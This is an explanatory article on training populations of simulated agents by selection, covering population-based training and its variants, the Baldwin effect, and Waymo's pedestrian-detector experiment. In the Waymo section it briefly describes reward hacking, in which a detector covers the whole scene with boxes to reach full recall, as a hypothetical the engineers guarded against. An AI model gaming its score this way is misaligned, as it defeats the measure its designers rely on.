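# Training populations of simulated agents by selection, and the unintended behaviour it produces

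## Learning within a lifetime and selection across generations

Researchers often train programs to drive, walk or play games by letting them practise in a simulated world. The programs usually learn through reinforcement learning, gradually changing their behaviour to collect more of some numerical reward. Many researchers train a whole group at once, copying the members that perform best, altering the copies a little and dropping the worst. This method of selection comes from biology. Belew (1990) points out in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture* that attempts to imitate evolution on a computer go back about as far as attempts to imitate neurons. Researchers have regularly combined the two since the late 1980s.

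Odd behaviour in a trained program may have any of three separate causes: the reward it learned from, the score used to choose which programs to copy, or the other programs it trained alongside.

In a simulation of a car on a closed track, the simulator is a program that stores the state of the car and the track and updates it every fraction of a second in response to the agent's actions. The agent is a second program, which receives observations, such as the car's speed and its distance to each edge of the track, and returns actions, which are to steer, accelerate or brake. Its policy is the function that turns observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. During training the agent also receives a reward after each action, for example one point for every metre gained and minus a hundred for touching the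 wall.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights to increase the total reward. Most current methods use gradients. They estimate from recorded driving which way to change each weight, take a small step that way, and repeat. The size of the step, or learning rate, is a hyperparameter, a setting that is not learned during training.

Fitness is a separate number from reward, used to compare one car with another. For a racing car, the obvious choice is lap time. Lap time makes a poor reward because it arrives only once a lap and doesn't show which of several hundred steering movements helped. So designers train the car with points for each metre it covers, then judge it by lap time. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) likewise distinguish the metric people care about from the objective that the gradient improves. They write that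 the two ought to be correlated but need not be equal.

### Two nested loops

In a population of twenty cars, each car has its own network and hyperparameters. In the inner loop, each car drives, collects reward and updates its weights. After some thousands of laps, the outer loop begins. A person or a script times all the cars, replaces the slowest with copies of the fastest, and varies the copies, for instance by raising or lowering their learning rates. One round of evaluating, selecting, copying and varying is called a generation.

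In symbols, a car starts with weights w, hyperparameters h and a reward function r. The inner loop computes new weights, w′ = learn(w, h, r). The outer loop measures the fitness F(w′) and uses it to choose the w, h and r of the next generation. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes both loops mathematically for thirty agents that learned to play Capture the Flag in a video game. Each agent's inner loop maximised the expected total of an internal reward, which the agent carried and which could itself evolve. The outer loop maximised the probability that the agent's team would win.

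The two loops differ in speed and in how much information they use from each lap. Sheneman and Hintze (2017), in *Machine Learned Learning Machines*, write that differential birth and death are the only feedback biological evolution receives. If a car takes nine corners well and hits the wall at the tenth, selection uses only one score, while reinforcement learning can use every observation, action and reward along the way. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, count this discarded information as a theoretical handicap of evolutionary algorithms. They also warn that running both loops takes a great deal of computation, since every generation contains a full course of learning. Selection's advantage is that it needs only a score, which need not be differentiable, so it can tune a learning rate or a reward function directly against lap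 time.

### What the offspring inherit

When a copy of a fast car replaces a slow one, the designer has to decide what to copy. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the new car receives the fast car's trained weights and continues learning from there. It is named after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that animals pass on what they acquire in life. Under Darwinian inheritance, the new car receives the weights and settings the fast car had before training, perhaps slightly altered, and has to learn the track again. In *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks*, Le (2019) applied the Darwinian rule to simulated foragers. Each forager adjusted its own network as it searched for food, but its offspring inherited none of those adjustments.

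Lamarck's theory failed in biology because it needs a way for changes in the body to alter the genes, and biology lacks one. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, gives the example of a short-necked animal that stretches to reach high leaves. For its young to inherit a longer neck, something would have to rewrite the parent's genes to match its habits. With a neural network this step can be trivial, because the weights changed by learning are the same weights passed to the copy. In population based training (PBT), networks learn by gradient while altered copies of strong members periodically replace weak ones, so the copies inherit what the strong members learned. Turney thought this direct inheritance would not be available in harder problems. In one of his systems, the genes set a bias for a program that learned decision trees, and no known algorithm could work out the bias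 from a finished tree.

*Lamarck's Revenge* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2023) compared Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit what their parents learned, with Darwinian inheritance, in which they do not. The two systems were otherwise identical. Both evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated modular robots, and each robot learned during its lifetime to visit a series of target points. After 30 generations the Lamarckian populations were about 25% fitter on average, and they had reached the Darwinian populations' final fitness by roughly generation 14. Their newborns scored better even before learning, since an inherited controller tended to suit a body like the parent's. Bodies in the Lamarckian populations also became alike sooner. Luo and colleagues interpret this as faster convergence on good bodies, which may well be right, but they also cite earlier work in which Lamarckian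 methods risked settling on a local optimum.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar ranking in a theoretical model. A Darwinian population in the model adapts only as individuals who already have the right behaviour multiply, so adaptation can take arbitrarily long if those individuals are rare at the start. A Lamarckian population, whose members inherit what others have learned, does not depend on how common those individuals are at the start, and it adapts faster if learning is effective enough.

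### How learning can guide selection without being inherited

Learning can affect how a Darwinian population evolves, as well as helping each individual while it lives. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) showed this with a small simulation in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*. James Mark Baldwin proposed the idea in 1896, and it is called the Baldwin effect.

"How Learning Can Guide Evolution" describes a neural network with 20 possible connections, each present or absent, where only one of the 2^20 arrangements (a little over a million) is useful. An individual with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right. Selection works by copying the better of two candidates, so it can't favour candidates that are closer to the useful arrangement.

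Hinton and Nowlan then allowed each gene a third form. A 1 fixes the connection as present and a 0 fixes it as absent, while a ? leaves it to a switch that the individual can set during its life. Learning is as crude as it could be: on every trial the individual sets all its switches at random, and if it hits the right arrangement it keeps it. Belew, who replicated the simulation, gives the numbers. There were 1,000 individuals with 1,000 guesses each, and at the start half of all genes were ?, a quarter 1 and a quarter 0. (By convention the right answer is all 1s.) An individual that succeeds after g guesses has

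fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − g) / 1,000

so that instant success scores 20 and failure scores 1.

An individual with even one 0 can never succeed, and only about three in the first thousand will have none. If one of those three has ten ?s, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each guess, and so about a 62% chance of succeeding within its lifetime. A descendant with only five ?s, and 1s in the other places, needs about 32 guesses and scores a little over 19. Learning therefore lets partly correct genes raise an individual's expected score, and the score rises further as the genes get closer to the answer, so selection has differences to act on. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, reports that the 0s vanish by about generation 20, leaving ?s and 1s in a ratio of roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

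Without learning, the evolutionary search never solved the problem. The winning set of genes is hard to find and also hard to pass on, because unless an individual that has it mates with a nearly identical partner, mixing their genes will probably break up the set. Hinton and Nowlan calculate that a good genotype leaves fewer than one good descendant on average without learning, and more than one with it.

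The saving is easy to overstate because, although twenty generations of 1,000 make only 20,000 individuals, far fewer than a million, those individuals could make up to 20 million guesses between them. The argument therefore depends on a guess taking far fewer resources than a new organism. That is plausible for animals but much less obvious for simulated cars, where practice laps use most of the computing. Hinton and Nowlan also concede that their landscape is an extreme case, and that the effect is of little interest where the landscape already slopes towards good solutions. However, Belew observes that blind guessing sets a lower bound on what a real learning method could contribute.

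The surviving ?s are also a puzzle. Hinton and Nowlan explain that there is little pressure to fix the last few connections, since a few guesses will set them. This explanation works for two or three undecided connections, but an individual with nine needs about 512 guesses on average and loses nearly half the available fitness. The simulation had no mutation, so once every individual carries a ? in some position, mating cannot bring the 1 back. This probably accounts for some of the surviving ?s.

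Turney complains that people who cite the Baldwin effect usually remember only its first half, that learning helps selection. The second half is that learning also takes time and energy and carries risk, so in a stable environment selection tends to replace learned behaviour with inborn behaviour. The formula above penalises learning by subtracting 0.019 from fitness for each guess.

Timing the cars after practice also fails to separate good starting weights from settings that make a car learn quickly. A car can come first for either reason, and selection will copy it regardless.

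### Three things called a population

In PBT the population is a set of parallel training runs. Each member is a complete network with its own hyperparameters, and members can be ranked, replaced and copied.

Evolution strategies, the family of methods in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), start from one list of weights and add random noise to produce many slightly different lists. Each variant is scored on how well it drives, but learns nothing while driving. The method then shifts the original weights towards the variants that scored well and discards the variants.

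In much of the recent driving research, the population is the simulated traffic. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes scenarios with up to 64 controlled agents, all running the same policy. This is self-play, which *TerraZero* (2026) defines as training an agent against copies of itself or its earlier checkpoints, so that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy does. Gigaflow, the best-known driving system of this kind, also uses self-play. These systems improve only through gradient updates, not through selection. Copying the best driver over the worst would change nothing, because both already have the same weights.

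| Population | What varies | What selection acts on | What learns by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel training runs (PBT) | Hyperparameters, sometimes the reward | Whole networks; strong ones replace weak ones | Each network's weights |
| Perturbed weight vectors (evolution strategies) | The weights, through random noise | Perturbations; those that score well pull the next weights towards them | Nothing during a variant's trial |
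| Agents in one simulated world (self-play driving) | Each agent's situation, in some systems its reward weights | Nothing | The one shared policy |

A project can fit two rows. The thirty Capture the Flag agents were parallel training runs under PBT, and they also played with and against one another. A habit that appeared among them could therefore have come partly from selection, from reinforcement learning, or from the players they happened to meet.

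### Why the failures happen in simulation

Selection only works if some cars drive better than others, and each car must drive enough to distinguish bad driving from bad luck. Luo and colleagues gave each robot 280 learning trials, with 25 offspring per generation, for a total of 7,000 trials per generation on a task much simpler than driving. On a real road, many of the equivalent trials would end in a crash.

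Competent drivers pose the opposite problem because they rarely fail. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* cites a human rate of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in the harder setting of San Francisco. Ranking two cars with crash rates near the first figure by crashes alone would require driving each one for millions of kilometres.

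Gradient learning also needs a great deal of experience. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) starts from the premise that reinforcement learning needs far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads, and *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) puts the requirement for self-play at billions of steps. At ten decisions a second, one billion steps is a little over three years of continuous driving. A simulator can run many cars at once, faster than real time, and can be reset after a crash.

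Photorealistic simulators such as CARLA model the driving environment in detail but run too slowly for training on this scale. Faster simulators leave out most of the scene, and until recently self-play driving results came only from policies that received the road and the other cars as lists of numbers instead of camera images.

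## Population based training: copying the winners and altering their settings

A simulator that runs many cars at once lets a designer train twenty networks side by side, each with its own learning rate. The simplest approach is random search, where the designer gives each network random settings, trains all twenty to the end and keeps the best. Most of the computing goes into networks that are discarded, including some that were clearly failing early. Population based training (PBT), which Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, starts the same way, but partway through training, a failing network can replace its weights with a copy of a better network's and continue from there.

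### The algorithm line by line

Every member of the population has weights θ, hyperparameters h, a latest score p and a count t of its training steps. Each member runs this loop:

```
repeat until training ends:
    θ ← step(θ | h)
    p ← eval(θ)
    if ready(p, t, population):
        h′, θ′ ← exploit(h, θ, p, population)
        if θ′ differs from θ:
            h, θ ← explore(h′, θ′, population)
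            p ← eval(θ)
    record the new θ, h, p and t + 1
```

At the end, PBT returns the weights with the highest score in the population.

*Step* is one gradient update. The notation step(θ|h) means that the new weights depend on the old weights and on the current hyperparameters.

*Eval* measures fitness. In the 2017 reinforcement learning experiments, fitness was the average total reward over the last ten episodes, where an episode is one complete attempt at the task. Selection and gradient learning were therefore optimising nearly the same quantity.

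*Ready* checks whether the member has trained for long enough since its last change. Jaderberg and colleagues waited one million to ten million steps of play, so that new settings had time to affect the score.

The *exploit* step determines whether a member abandons its own weights. Under truncation selection, a member in the bottom 20% picks one at random from the top 20% and copies its weights and hyperparameters. In a population of twenty cars, the worst four each copy one of the best four, and the other twelve carry on as before. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule, in which a member picks any other member at random and copies it only if the other's last ten scores are better by a statistically significant margin. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026), a theoretical treatment, uses a softer rule, in which the probability of copying a member is proportional to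 e^F, where F is that member's fitness. A member one point fitter than another is then about 2.7 times as likely to be copied.

*Explore* alters the copied hyperparameters in one of two ways. Perturbing multiplies each one by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, so a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0012 or 0.0008. Resampling draws a new value from the range the designer set at the start. Perturbing stays close to settings that have just worked, but large changes take many steps. A tenfold increase takes 13, even if every step goes upwards. Resampling can make the same change in one step, but it can just as easily draw a bad value.

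Members of the population train without waiting for one another. Each one writes its score, weights and hyperparameters to shared storage, where a poorly performing member can copy from a better one while the better one keeps training. Jaderberg and colleagues point out that an ordinary shared file system is enough, so anyone already running random search needs to add very little.

### What the algorithm is searching for

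Over a training run of T steps, a network passes through T updates, each with its own hyperparameters:

optimise(θ | h₁, …, h_T) = step( … step(step(θ | h₁) | h₂) … | h_T)

The aim is to find the sequence of settings h₁, …, h_T for which eval(optimise(θ | h₁, …, h_T)) is highest. Trying every sequence is impractical. With three possible learning rates at each of twenty points in training, there are 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion, and testing each one takes a full training run. PBT instead builds a few sequences step by step, extending those whose networks are performing best so far. This search is greedy, so it can drop a sequence that would have produced a better network later.

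Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate the search with a model that has only two weights, θ₀ and θ₁. Its true score is

Q = 1.2 − (θ₀² + θ₁²)

which peaks at 1.2 when both weights are zero. The learner doesn't know this formula and can only read off the value of Q, much as a driver reads a lap time. For its gradient steps it has a substitute:

Q̂ = 1.2 − (h₀θ₀² + h₁θ₁²)

The hyperparameters h₀ and h₁ set how strongly each weight is pulled towards zero. If h₁ is 0, θ₁ never moves.

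Two workers start at (0.9, 0.9), where Q = 1.2 − 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.42. One has h = (1, 0) and can shrink only θ₀. However long it trains, θ₁ stays at 0.9 and its score stops at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. The other has h = (0, 1), so it can shrink only θ₁ and stops at the same score. A random search that tried only these two settings would end with a best score of 0.39.

Under PBT, the weaker worker copies the better one's weights every four steps. Suppose each step shrinks the weight it acts on by a tenth. After four steps the workers are at (0.59, 0.90) and (0.90, 0.59), and both score 0.04. Suppose the second worker breaks the tie by copying the first's weights while keeping its own h. Four steps later it is at (0.59, 0.59) and scores 0.50, which is more than either worker could reach alone. The first worker, at (0.39, 0.90), scores only 0.24, so it copies the second's weights and continues to shrink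 θ₀. After sixteen steps the better worker is at (0.39, 0.39) with a score of 0.90, and further rounds bring the score closer to 1.2.

Jaderberg and colleagues tested each half of the method separately. Copying gave most of the improvement in this example, and altering the settings added a little. Copying alone can only work here if the copier keeps its own h. If it also took the other worker's h, both workers would shrink only θ₀. In the paper's neural network experiments, members copy the hyperparameters along with the weights, so the explore step has to make the copies differ again. Changing h from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), for example, would let a single worker shrink both θ₀ and θ₁.

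### Selecting on a score that gradients cannot follow

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a tiny change in it would affect the score, but many scores that people care about don't change smoothly. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with one written by a person. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the translation and its BLEU score the same, but a slightly larger change can replace a word and make the score jump. Researchers therefore train translation networks on a smoother objective, the probability the network gives to the correct next word.

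Jaderberg and colleagues trained 32 English-to-German translation networks by gradient descent and selected among them directly by BLEU. The baseline used learning rates and other settings already tuned extensively by hand and by automatic search. PBT raised BLEU from 23.71 to 24.23 on the sentences used for selection, and from 22.30 to 22.65 on separate test sentences. The gain was smaller on the test sentences, as one would expect if some networks had won by suiting the particular sentences used for selection.

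Jaderberg and colleagues had the same concern when they trained image generators. The usual measure of a generator's quality, the Inception score, depends on a separate network that classifies the images. They selected generators with one classifier and reported results with another, because selecting on the reported score could have fitted the generators to the test. The score rose from 6.45 to 6.89 when measured with the second classifier.

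### Why the settings should change during training

A constant learning rate is one possible schedule, so the best schedule is at least as good as the best constant rate, and it is often better. Early in training the weights are far from any good solution and large steps save time, but later large steps overshoot. In the translation experiment, PBT found a learning rate schedule that started low, jumped by three orders of magnitude and then decayed roughly exponentially, much like the schedule experts had worked out by hand.

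Another reason to change settings in reinforcement learning is that an agent's behaviour determines what it learns from. A car that can't get round the first corner collects data only about that corner. Once it can, it reaches new parts of the track, and a setting that suited the corner may not suit them. On one maze task, PBT gradually lengthened the stretch of experience used in each update. Jaderberg and colleagues say this allowed the agent to use its memory better and so remember where the goal was.

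They also tested whether changing the hyperparameters during training mattered. They took the values PBT had reached by the end of training and used them as fixed settings from the start, which did worse than the full method. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They combined the final settings of eight PBT learners into one fixed set and trained eight new models with it. These did better than models trained with the original settings, but not as well as the PBT population.

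Neither test isolates the effect of the schedule, because the reruns also left out weight copying. Another test in the 2017 work compared parts of the method with random search, using twenty workers on four levels of the game environment DeepMind Lab. Full PBT beat random search on all four levels. Copying only the weights beat it on two levels and lost on the other two. Copying and altering only the hyperparameters won on one level and lost on three, sometimes badly. On these levels, selection helped consistently only when a good network's weights and hyperparameters were copied together. Four levels are too few to establish how much each part contributes.

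### The first reinforcement learning experiments

The main experiments covered three groups of games, each with a different kind of agent. DeepMind Lab is a set of three-dimensional, first-person tasks, many of them mazes. The Atari games are old console games that the agent plays using the screen image, and the StarCraft II tasks are short exercises from the strategy game. The baseline was random search with the same number of workers, trained for the same number of steps. Scores are for the best agent in each population, as a percentage of human performance, averaged over the tasks.

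| Tasks | Agent | Population | Random search | PBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab, 15 levels | UNREAL | 40 | 93% | 106% |
| Atari, 4 games | Feudal Networks | 80 | 147% | 181% |
| StarCraft II, 6 exercises | A3C | 30 | 36% | 39% |

The agents date from 2017, so the comparison between the last two columns is more useful than the figures in either. Results also varied a good deal between tasks. On Ms Pac-Man the score rose from 6,506 to 9,001, and on one StarCraft II combat exercise from 94.6 to 124.7. On three of the fifteen DeepMind Lab levels, PBT did no better than random search. For Atari, Jaderberg and colleagues picked games on which the agent, Feudal Networks, had a particularly large advantage over a simpler design. This doesn't obviously favour PBT, since both methods were tested on the same games, but it makes the 181% a poor guide to Atari games in general.

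Population size made a large difference. With ten workers, PBT scored lower than random search on two of the four Atari games, including Amidar, where it scored 1,511 against 1,742. With eighty workers, it scored 3,018 on Amidar against 2,055 for random search. Extra workers give both methods more chances to draw good settings, but they also give PBT more good networks to copy and more variety to carry into later rounds. Jaderberg and colleagues found strong and consistent gains from populations of 20 to 40, with diminishing returns beyond that.

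### What it costs

PBT with forty workers uses about as much computing as random search with forty workers and takes about as long as training one network, if all forty can run at the same time. In hand tuning, a researcher trains one network, looks at the result, changes the settings and trains again, which needs less hardware but much more time.

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, each of the eight learners trained for 66 hours on four graphics processors (GPUs), a total of 2,112 GPU-hours. Running the same eight one after another on four GPUs would take 22 days. A person tuning by hand might stop after the third run or still be looking after the twentieth. PBT didn't entirely replace hand tuning in this project. Xu and colleagues had already tuned the starting settings for the main experiments through a series of trial runs, which the 2,112 GPU-hours don't include.

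PBT has its own settings, and the interval between selections greatly affects its results. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts*, tried intervals of 1%, 3.3%, 10% and 33.3% of the training budget with five versions of PBT. On Humanoid, in which a simulated human figure learns to move, the versions did best with the longer intervals. On Hopper, which has a one-legged robot, they did best with the shorter ones. Trying all four intervals to find the right one requires running PBT four times.

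### PB2: choosing the next settings with a model

Random perturbation doesn't use what other members have already tried. If ten cars have done badly with a high learning rate, PBT may still raise the rate of the eleventh. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) introduced PB2, which keeps the copying of weights but replaces the explore step with a model of which settings are likely to help. "Bandits" in the title refers to the bandit problem, in which a gambler has to divide plays between slot machines that have paid well and machines that are largely untried.

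In PB2 the machines are settings and the payout is improvement. After each interval, every agent records its settings x, the time t and the change in its score since the last interval. PB2 fits a Gaussian process to these records. This is a statistical model that gives, for any settings, a predicted improvement μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), which is large where there are few records nearby. The next settings are those that maximise

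μ(x) + √β · σ(x)

where β controls how much uncertainty counts in a setting's favour. With √β = 1, settings with a predicted gain of 4 and an uncertainty of 3 beat settings with a predicted gain of 5 and an uncertainty of 1. The first may turn out worse, but trying them teaches the model more.

PB2 adapts this to a population in training in two ways. First, it gives older records less weight, because good settings change over time. It multiplies the assumed correlation between rounds i and j by (1 − ω)^(|i−j|/2), where ω is a rate of change estimated from the data. If ω is 0.1, the correlation between rounds ten apart falls to 59% of what it would otherwise be. Second, when several agents need new settings at once, PB2 assigns them one at a time. After each choice, it reduces the estimated uncertainty around those settings without waiting for a result, so that the next agent gets different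 ones.

Parker-Holder and colleagues also proved a guarantee that PBT lacks. They define regret as the gap, in each round, between the improvement the best possible settings would have given and the improvement the population got. If the best settings change slowly enough, average regret per round shrinks towards zero as training continues. The guarantee does not hold if each round is unrelated to the last. Because regret is measured against the largest gain available in each round from the population's current networks, a method could meet the guarantee and still miss a schedule that progresses slowly at first but ends with a better result.

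They tested PB2 on four small control tasks, with ten repeats of each experiment. The table gives the median best reward. ASHA starts many training runs and stops the weak ones early.

| Task | Population | Random search | ASHA | PBT | PB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 234 | 236 | 223 | 276 |
| LunarLander | 4 | 161 | 213 | 159 | 235 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,638 | 1,819 | 1,492 | 2,346 |
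| InvertedDoublePendulum | 4 | 8,094 | 7,899 | 8,893 | 8,179 |
| BipedalWalker | 8 | 240 | 255 | 277 | 291 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 175 | 231 | 247 | 275 |

With four agents, PBT did worse than random search on three of the four tasks, which is consistent with the weak results for small populations in 2017. PB2 did better than PBT on those three tasks but worse on the pendulum, which Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest may be simple enough to need little adaptation. With eight agents the gap between PBT and PB2 narrowed, and with sixteen both solved BipedalWalker, though PB2 solved it sooner.

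PB2's advantage was greatest when the designer had chosen a bad range. In one test the batch size, the amount of experience used for each round of updates, started anywhere between 5,000 and 200,000 in a run of only a million steps. PB2 reached a median score of 203 on BipedalWalker, and PBT reached −12. PBT lowers a setting by multiplying it by 0.8, so it would need 17 decreases in a row to get from 200,000 to 5,000, and the run had only about twenty intervals. PB2 can choose any value in the range at any interval.

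*Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021) notes that the original PB2 still picked at random among settings that are categories instead of numbers, such as the choice between two learning algorithms, and proposes an extension. In *Meta-Learning Population-Based Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, Hog and colleagues (2025) started the model with data from other environments, and their version beat PB2 on two families of tasks. The many variants are hard to rank on published results alone because, according to *To be greedy, or not to be* (2025), papers that propose a new variant differ in their tasks and test settings, and don't always compare it with the best earlier one.

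### Where PBT is used in 2025 and 2026

PBT is now a standard option in general-purpose machine learning software. Ray, a library for running and tuning machine learning jobs, includes it and teaches it in a tutorial, *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization*. Ray's default settings are close to those used in 2017. The bottom quarter of the population copies the top quarter, and each copied setting has a 25% chance of being resampled and is otherwise multiplied by 1.2 or 0.8.

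Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots, also includes PBT, but its documentation page, *Population Based Training*, describes a different selection rule. A policy counts as an underperformer only if its score is far enough below the population's average, and as a leader only if it is far enough above. When all the policies score about the same, none is replaced. Truncation selection would still replace the bottom fifth, even if they scored lower only by chance.

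Parker-Holder and colleagues named the self-driving car company Waymo as an industrial user of PBT in 2020. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) describes PBT as popular among reinforcement learning practitioners. One of the works it cites for this is *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), which presented Gigaflow. If Gigaflow's training used PBT, it would have selected among whole networks, not among the cars in Gigaflow's traffic.

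Language models are a newer application of PBT. Xu and colleagues write that it has had little use in the reinforcement learning that follows a language model's initial training, and they adapted the algorithm for this in several ways. Learners are compared after equal amounts of training, so that none gets ahead just by having trained longer. A learner copies another only if it is well behind. If the gap is smaller, it keeps its own weights and changes only its settings. On four sets of reasoning and tool-use tasks, eight learners trained this way did better on average than eight independent runs with the same computing budget.

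The most detailed results are for Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles. Xu and colleagues compared good starting settings with deliberately poor ones, and also ran a version that copied weights but never altered the settings. The figures are percentages of test puzzles solved, averaged over the last fifth of training. The best learner is the one that scored highest on separate validation puzzles.

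| Method | Good settings: average | Good settings: best learner | Poor settings: average | Poor settings: best learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight independent runs | 75.40 | 78.00 | 40.87 | 45.86 |
| Copying only | 77.73 | 77.76 | 70.07 | 70.47 |
| Copying and altered settings | 77.59 | 78.12 | 76.40 | 76.74 |

With poor settings, the independent runs improved at first and then collapsed. Copying alone prevented most of the damage. All eight learners kept the same poor settings throughout, but a learner that fell behind could restart from one that hadn't. Altering the settings added another six points. With good settings, the best independent run scored 78.00 and the best PBT learner scored 78.12. A developer who needed only one model and already had good settings would have gained very little from PBT on these puzzles.

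## Short-sighted selection, luck and lost variety: the Waymo experiment and later fixes

PBT selects networks by their latest scores, so it can drop a network that would have done better later, or copy one that was merely lucky. After enough copying, every network may descend from the same ancestor. Engineers at Waymo ran into the first problem, short-sighted selection, in 2019 in an experiment that otherwise went well, and tried to correct it by keeping the population varied.

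### The Waymo experiment

Waymo and DeepMind used PBT to train a network that draws boxes around the pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists picked up by a car's sensors. *How evolutionary selection can train more capable self-driving cars* (Chen, 2019) describes the work. The network didn't steer or brake, and it learned from graded examples rather than from driving in a simulated world. It was only one of several networks that Waymo's cars use, along with other methods, to find road users.

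Recall is the share of the pedestrians in a scene that such a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that really are pedestrians. Either is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A network that covered the whole scene with boxes would miss nobody, which would be a simple case of reward hacking. Waymo and DeepMind therefore aimed to keep recall above 99% while reducing false positives, the boxes with no pedestrian in them.

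Suppose a set of scenes contains 1,000 pedestrians. A network with 99% recall finds 990. If it also draws 500 false boxes, its precision is 990/1,490, or 66%. Cutting the false boxes by 24%, to 380, raises precision to 72%. PBT could select directly for the fewest false boxes at 99% recall, as it had selected translation networks by BLEU.

The networks learned from a training set of examples and competed on a separate validation set, so a network couldn't win by memorising the examples it had trained on. The engineers measured final performance on a third set, the evaluation set, which they hadn't used for training or competition. PBT also needed a score for every network every 15 minutes, far more often than researchers usually test a network in training, so Waymo spread each evaluation over hundreds of machines in Google's data centres.

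Chen reports that PBT reduced false positives by 24% compared with the hand-tuned network and kept recall high. A network trained with the schedule PBT found also outperformed Waymo's previous network with half the training time and resources, and the search used half as much computing as random search. Waymo later applied PBT to many of its other models.

These figures come from the companies themselves. DeepMind published them on its website, and Waymo's *How Evolutionary Selection Can Train More Capable Self-Driving Cars* (2019) has almost the same text. Neither version gives the size of the population, the number of false positives or the number of times the engineers repeated the experiment, so it's hard to judge how much the 24% might vary from run to run.

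### Why late bloomers lose

During the experiment, the engineers noticed that PBT put networks at a disadvantage if their settings improved results only after long training. The learning rate is the clearest example. Large steps overshoot near a good solution, so lowering the rate raises the score at once but slows the search for a better one.

Suppose cars A and B have equal scores. Car A keeps a high learning rate and gains 2 points in every interval between selections. Car B cuts its rate, gains 5 points at once and then gains 0.5 points per interval. After one interval, B has gained 5.5 points and A only 2. After four intervals, A is ahead by 8 to 7 and can still gain the 5 points by cutting its rate later. If selection happens after every interval, A may be eliminated before it overtakes B.

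Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured the damage on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs. The usual hand-tuned schedule raises the learning rate over the first five passes through the data, then holds it steady except for tenfold cuts at the thirtieth, sixtieth and eightieth passes. PBT, with 50 networks, began lowering the rate almost immediately. New networks trained with the schedules it found classified 71.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for the hand-tuned schedule.

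Doulazmi and colleagues call this hyperparameter collapse. Networks with high learning rates lose, and copies of networks with low rates replace them. The explore step can raise a copied rate, but only by about a quarter at a time, and the copy with the higher rate may well lose the next round.

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* shows mathematically when selection would avoid this. If there is a single best setting and selection is strong enough, the population's average setting moves towards that setting exponentially fast. But the proof assumes that the weights have practically settled between one selection and the next, so it doesn't cover late bloomers, whose weights are still changing.

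Using a statistical model to choose new settings, as PB2 does, doesn't solve the problem. *To be greedy, or not to be* found that the PBT variants that do this tend to be greedier than the others. The greedier variants still do well on some tasks, where quick gains also lead to the best final result.

### Selecting on the rate of improvement

Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy, FIRE PBT, splits the population into a chain of sub-populations. The last one runs ordinary PBT and soon settles on low learning rates. The one before it favours networks that would improve fastest if they switched to those low rates. A network with a poor score can therefore survive if its weights are a good starting point for the next sub-population.

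Some of the workers, called evaluators, test this. An evaluator copies the weights of a network in the earlier sub-population and the settings of the best network in the later one, then records its accuracy as it trains.

A poor network often improves faster than a good one because it has more to learn. FIRE PBT therefore compares two evaluators only from the point where their scores are level. For example, if one evaluator starts at 70% accuracy and reaches 72% in 1,000 steps, and another starts at 60% but takes 1,000 steps to go from 70% to 74%, the second is better by two percentage points. A network's fitness is the sum of these differences over all its comparisons.

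If an evaluator improves significantly faster than the network whose settings it borrowed, that network copies the evaluator's weights. Weights therefore move down the chain, so the final network has trained with high learning rates first and lower ones later, much as a person would have arranged it.

The ImageNet results below are percentages, averaged over five runs. The final column gives the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on all the training images, using the schedule each method found.

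| Method | Workers | Best validation accuracy | Test accuracy of the same network | Test accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned schedule | 50 | 80.49 | 76.04 | 76.60 |
| PBT | 50 | 75.78 | 70.91 | 71.69 |
| FIRE PBT | 22 | 80.07 | 76.17 | 76.04 |
| FIRE PBT | 36 | 80.36 | 76.43 | 76.36 |
| FIRE PBT | 50 | 80.59 | 76.06 | 76.51 |

FIRE PBT recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, even with 22 workers, but it didn't beat an existing schedule. It would be more useful on a task where nobody knows a good schedule. Dalibard and Jaderberg also used it to train two simulated bodies, Ant and Humanoid, to move, with 50 workers and three runs per method. FIRE PBT learned faster than PBT and random search and reached higher scores.

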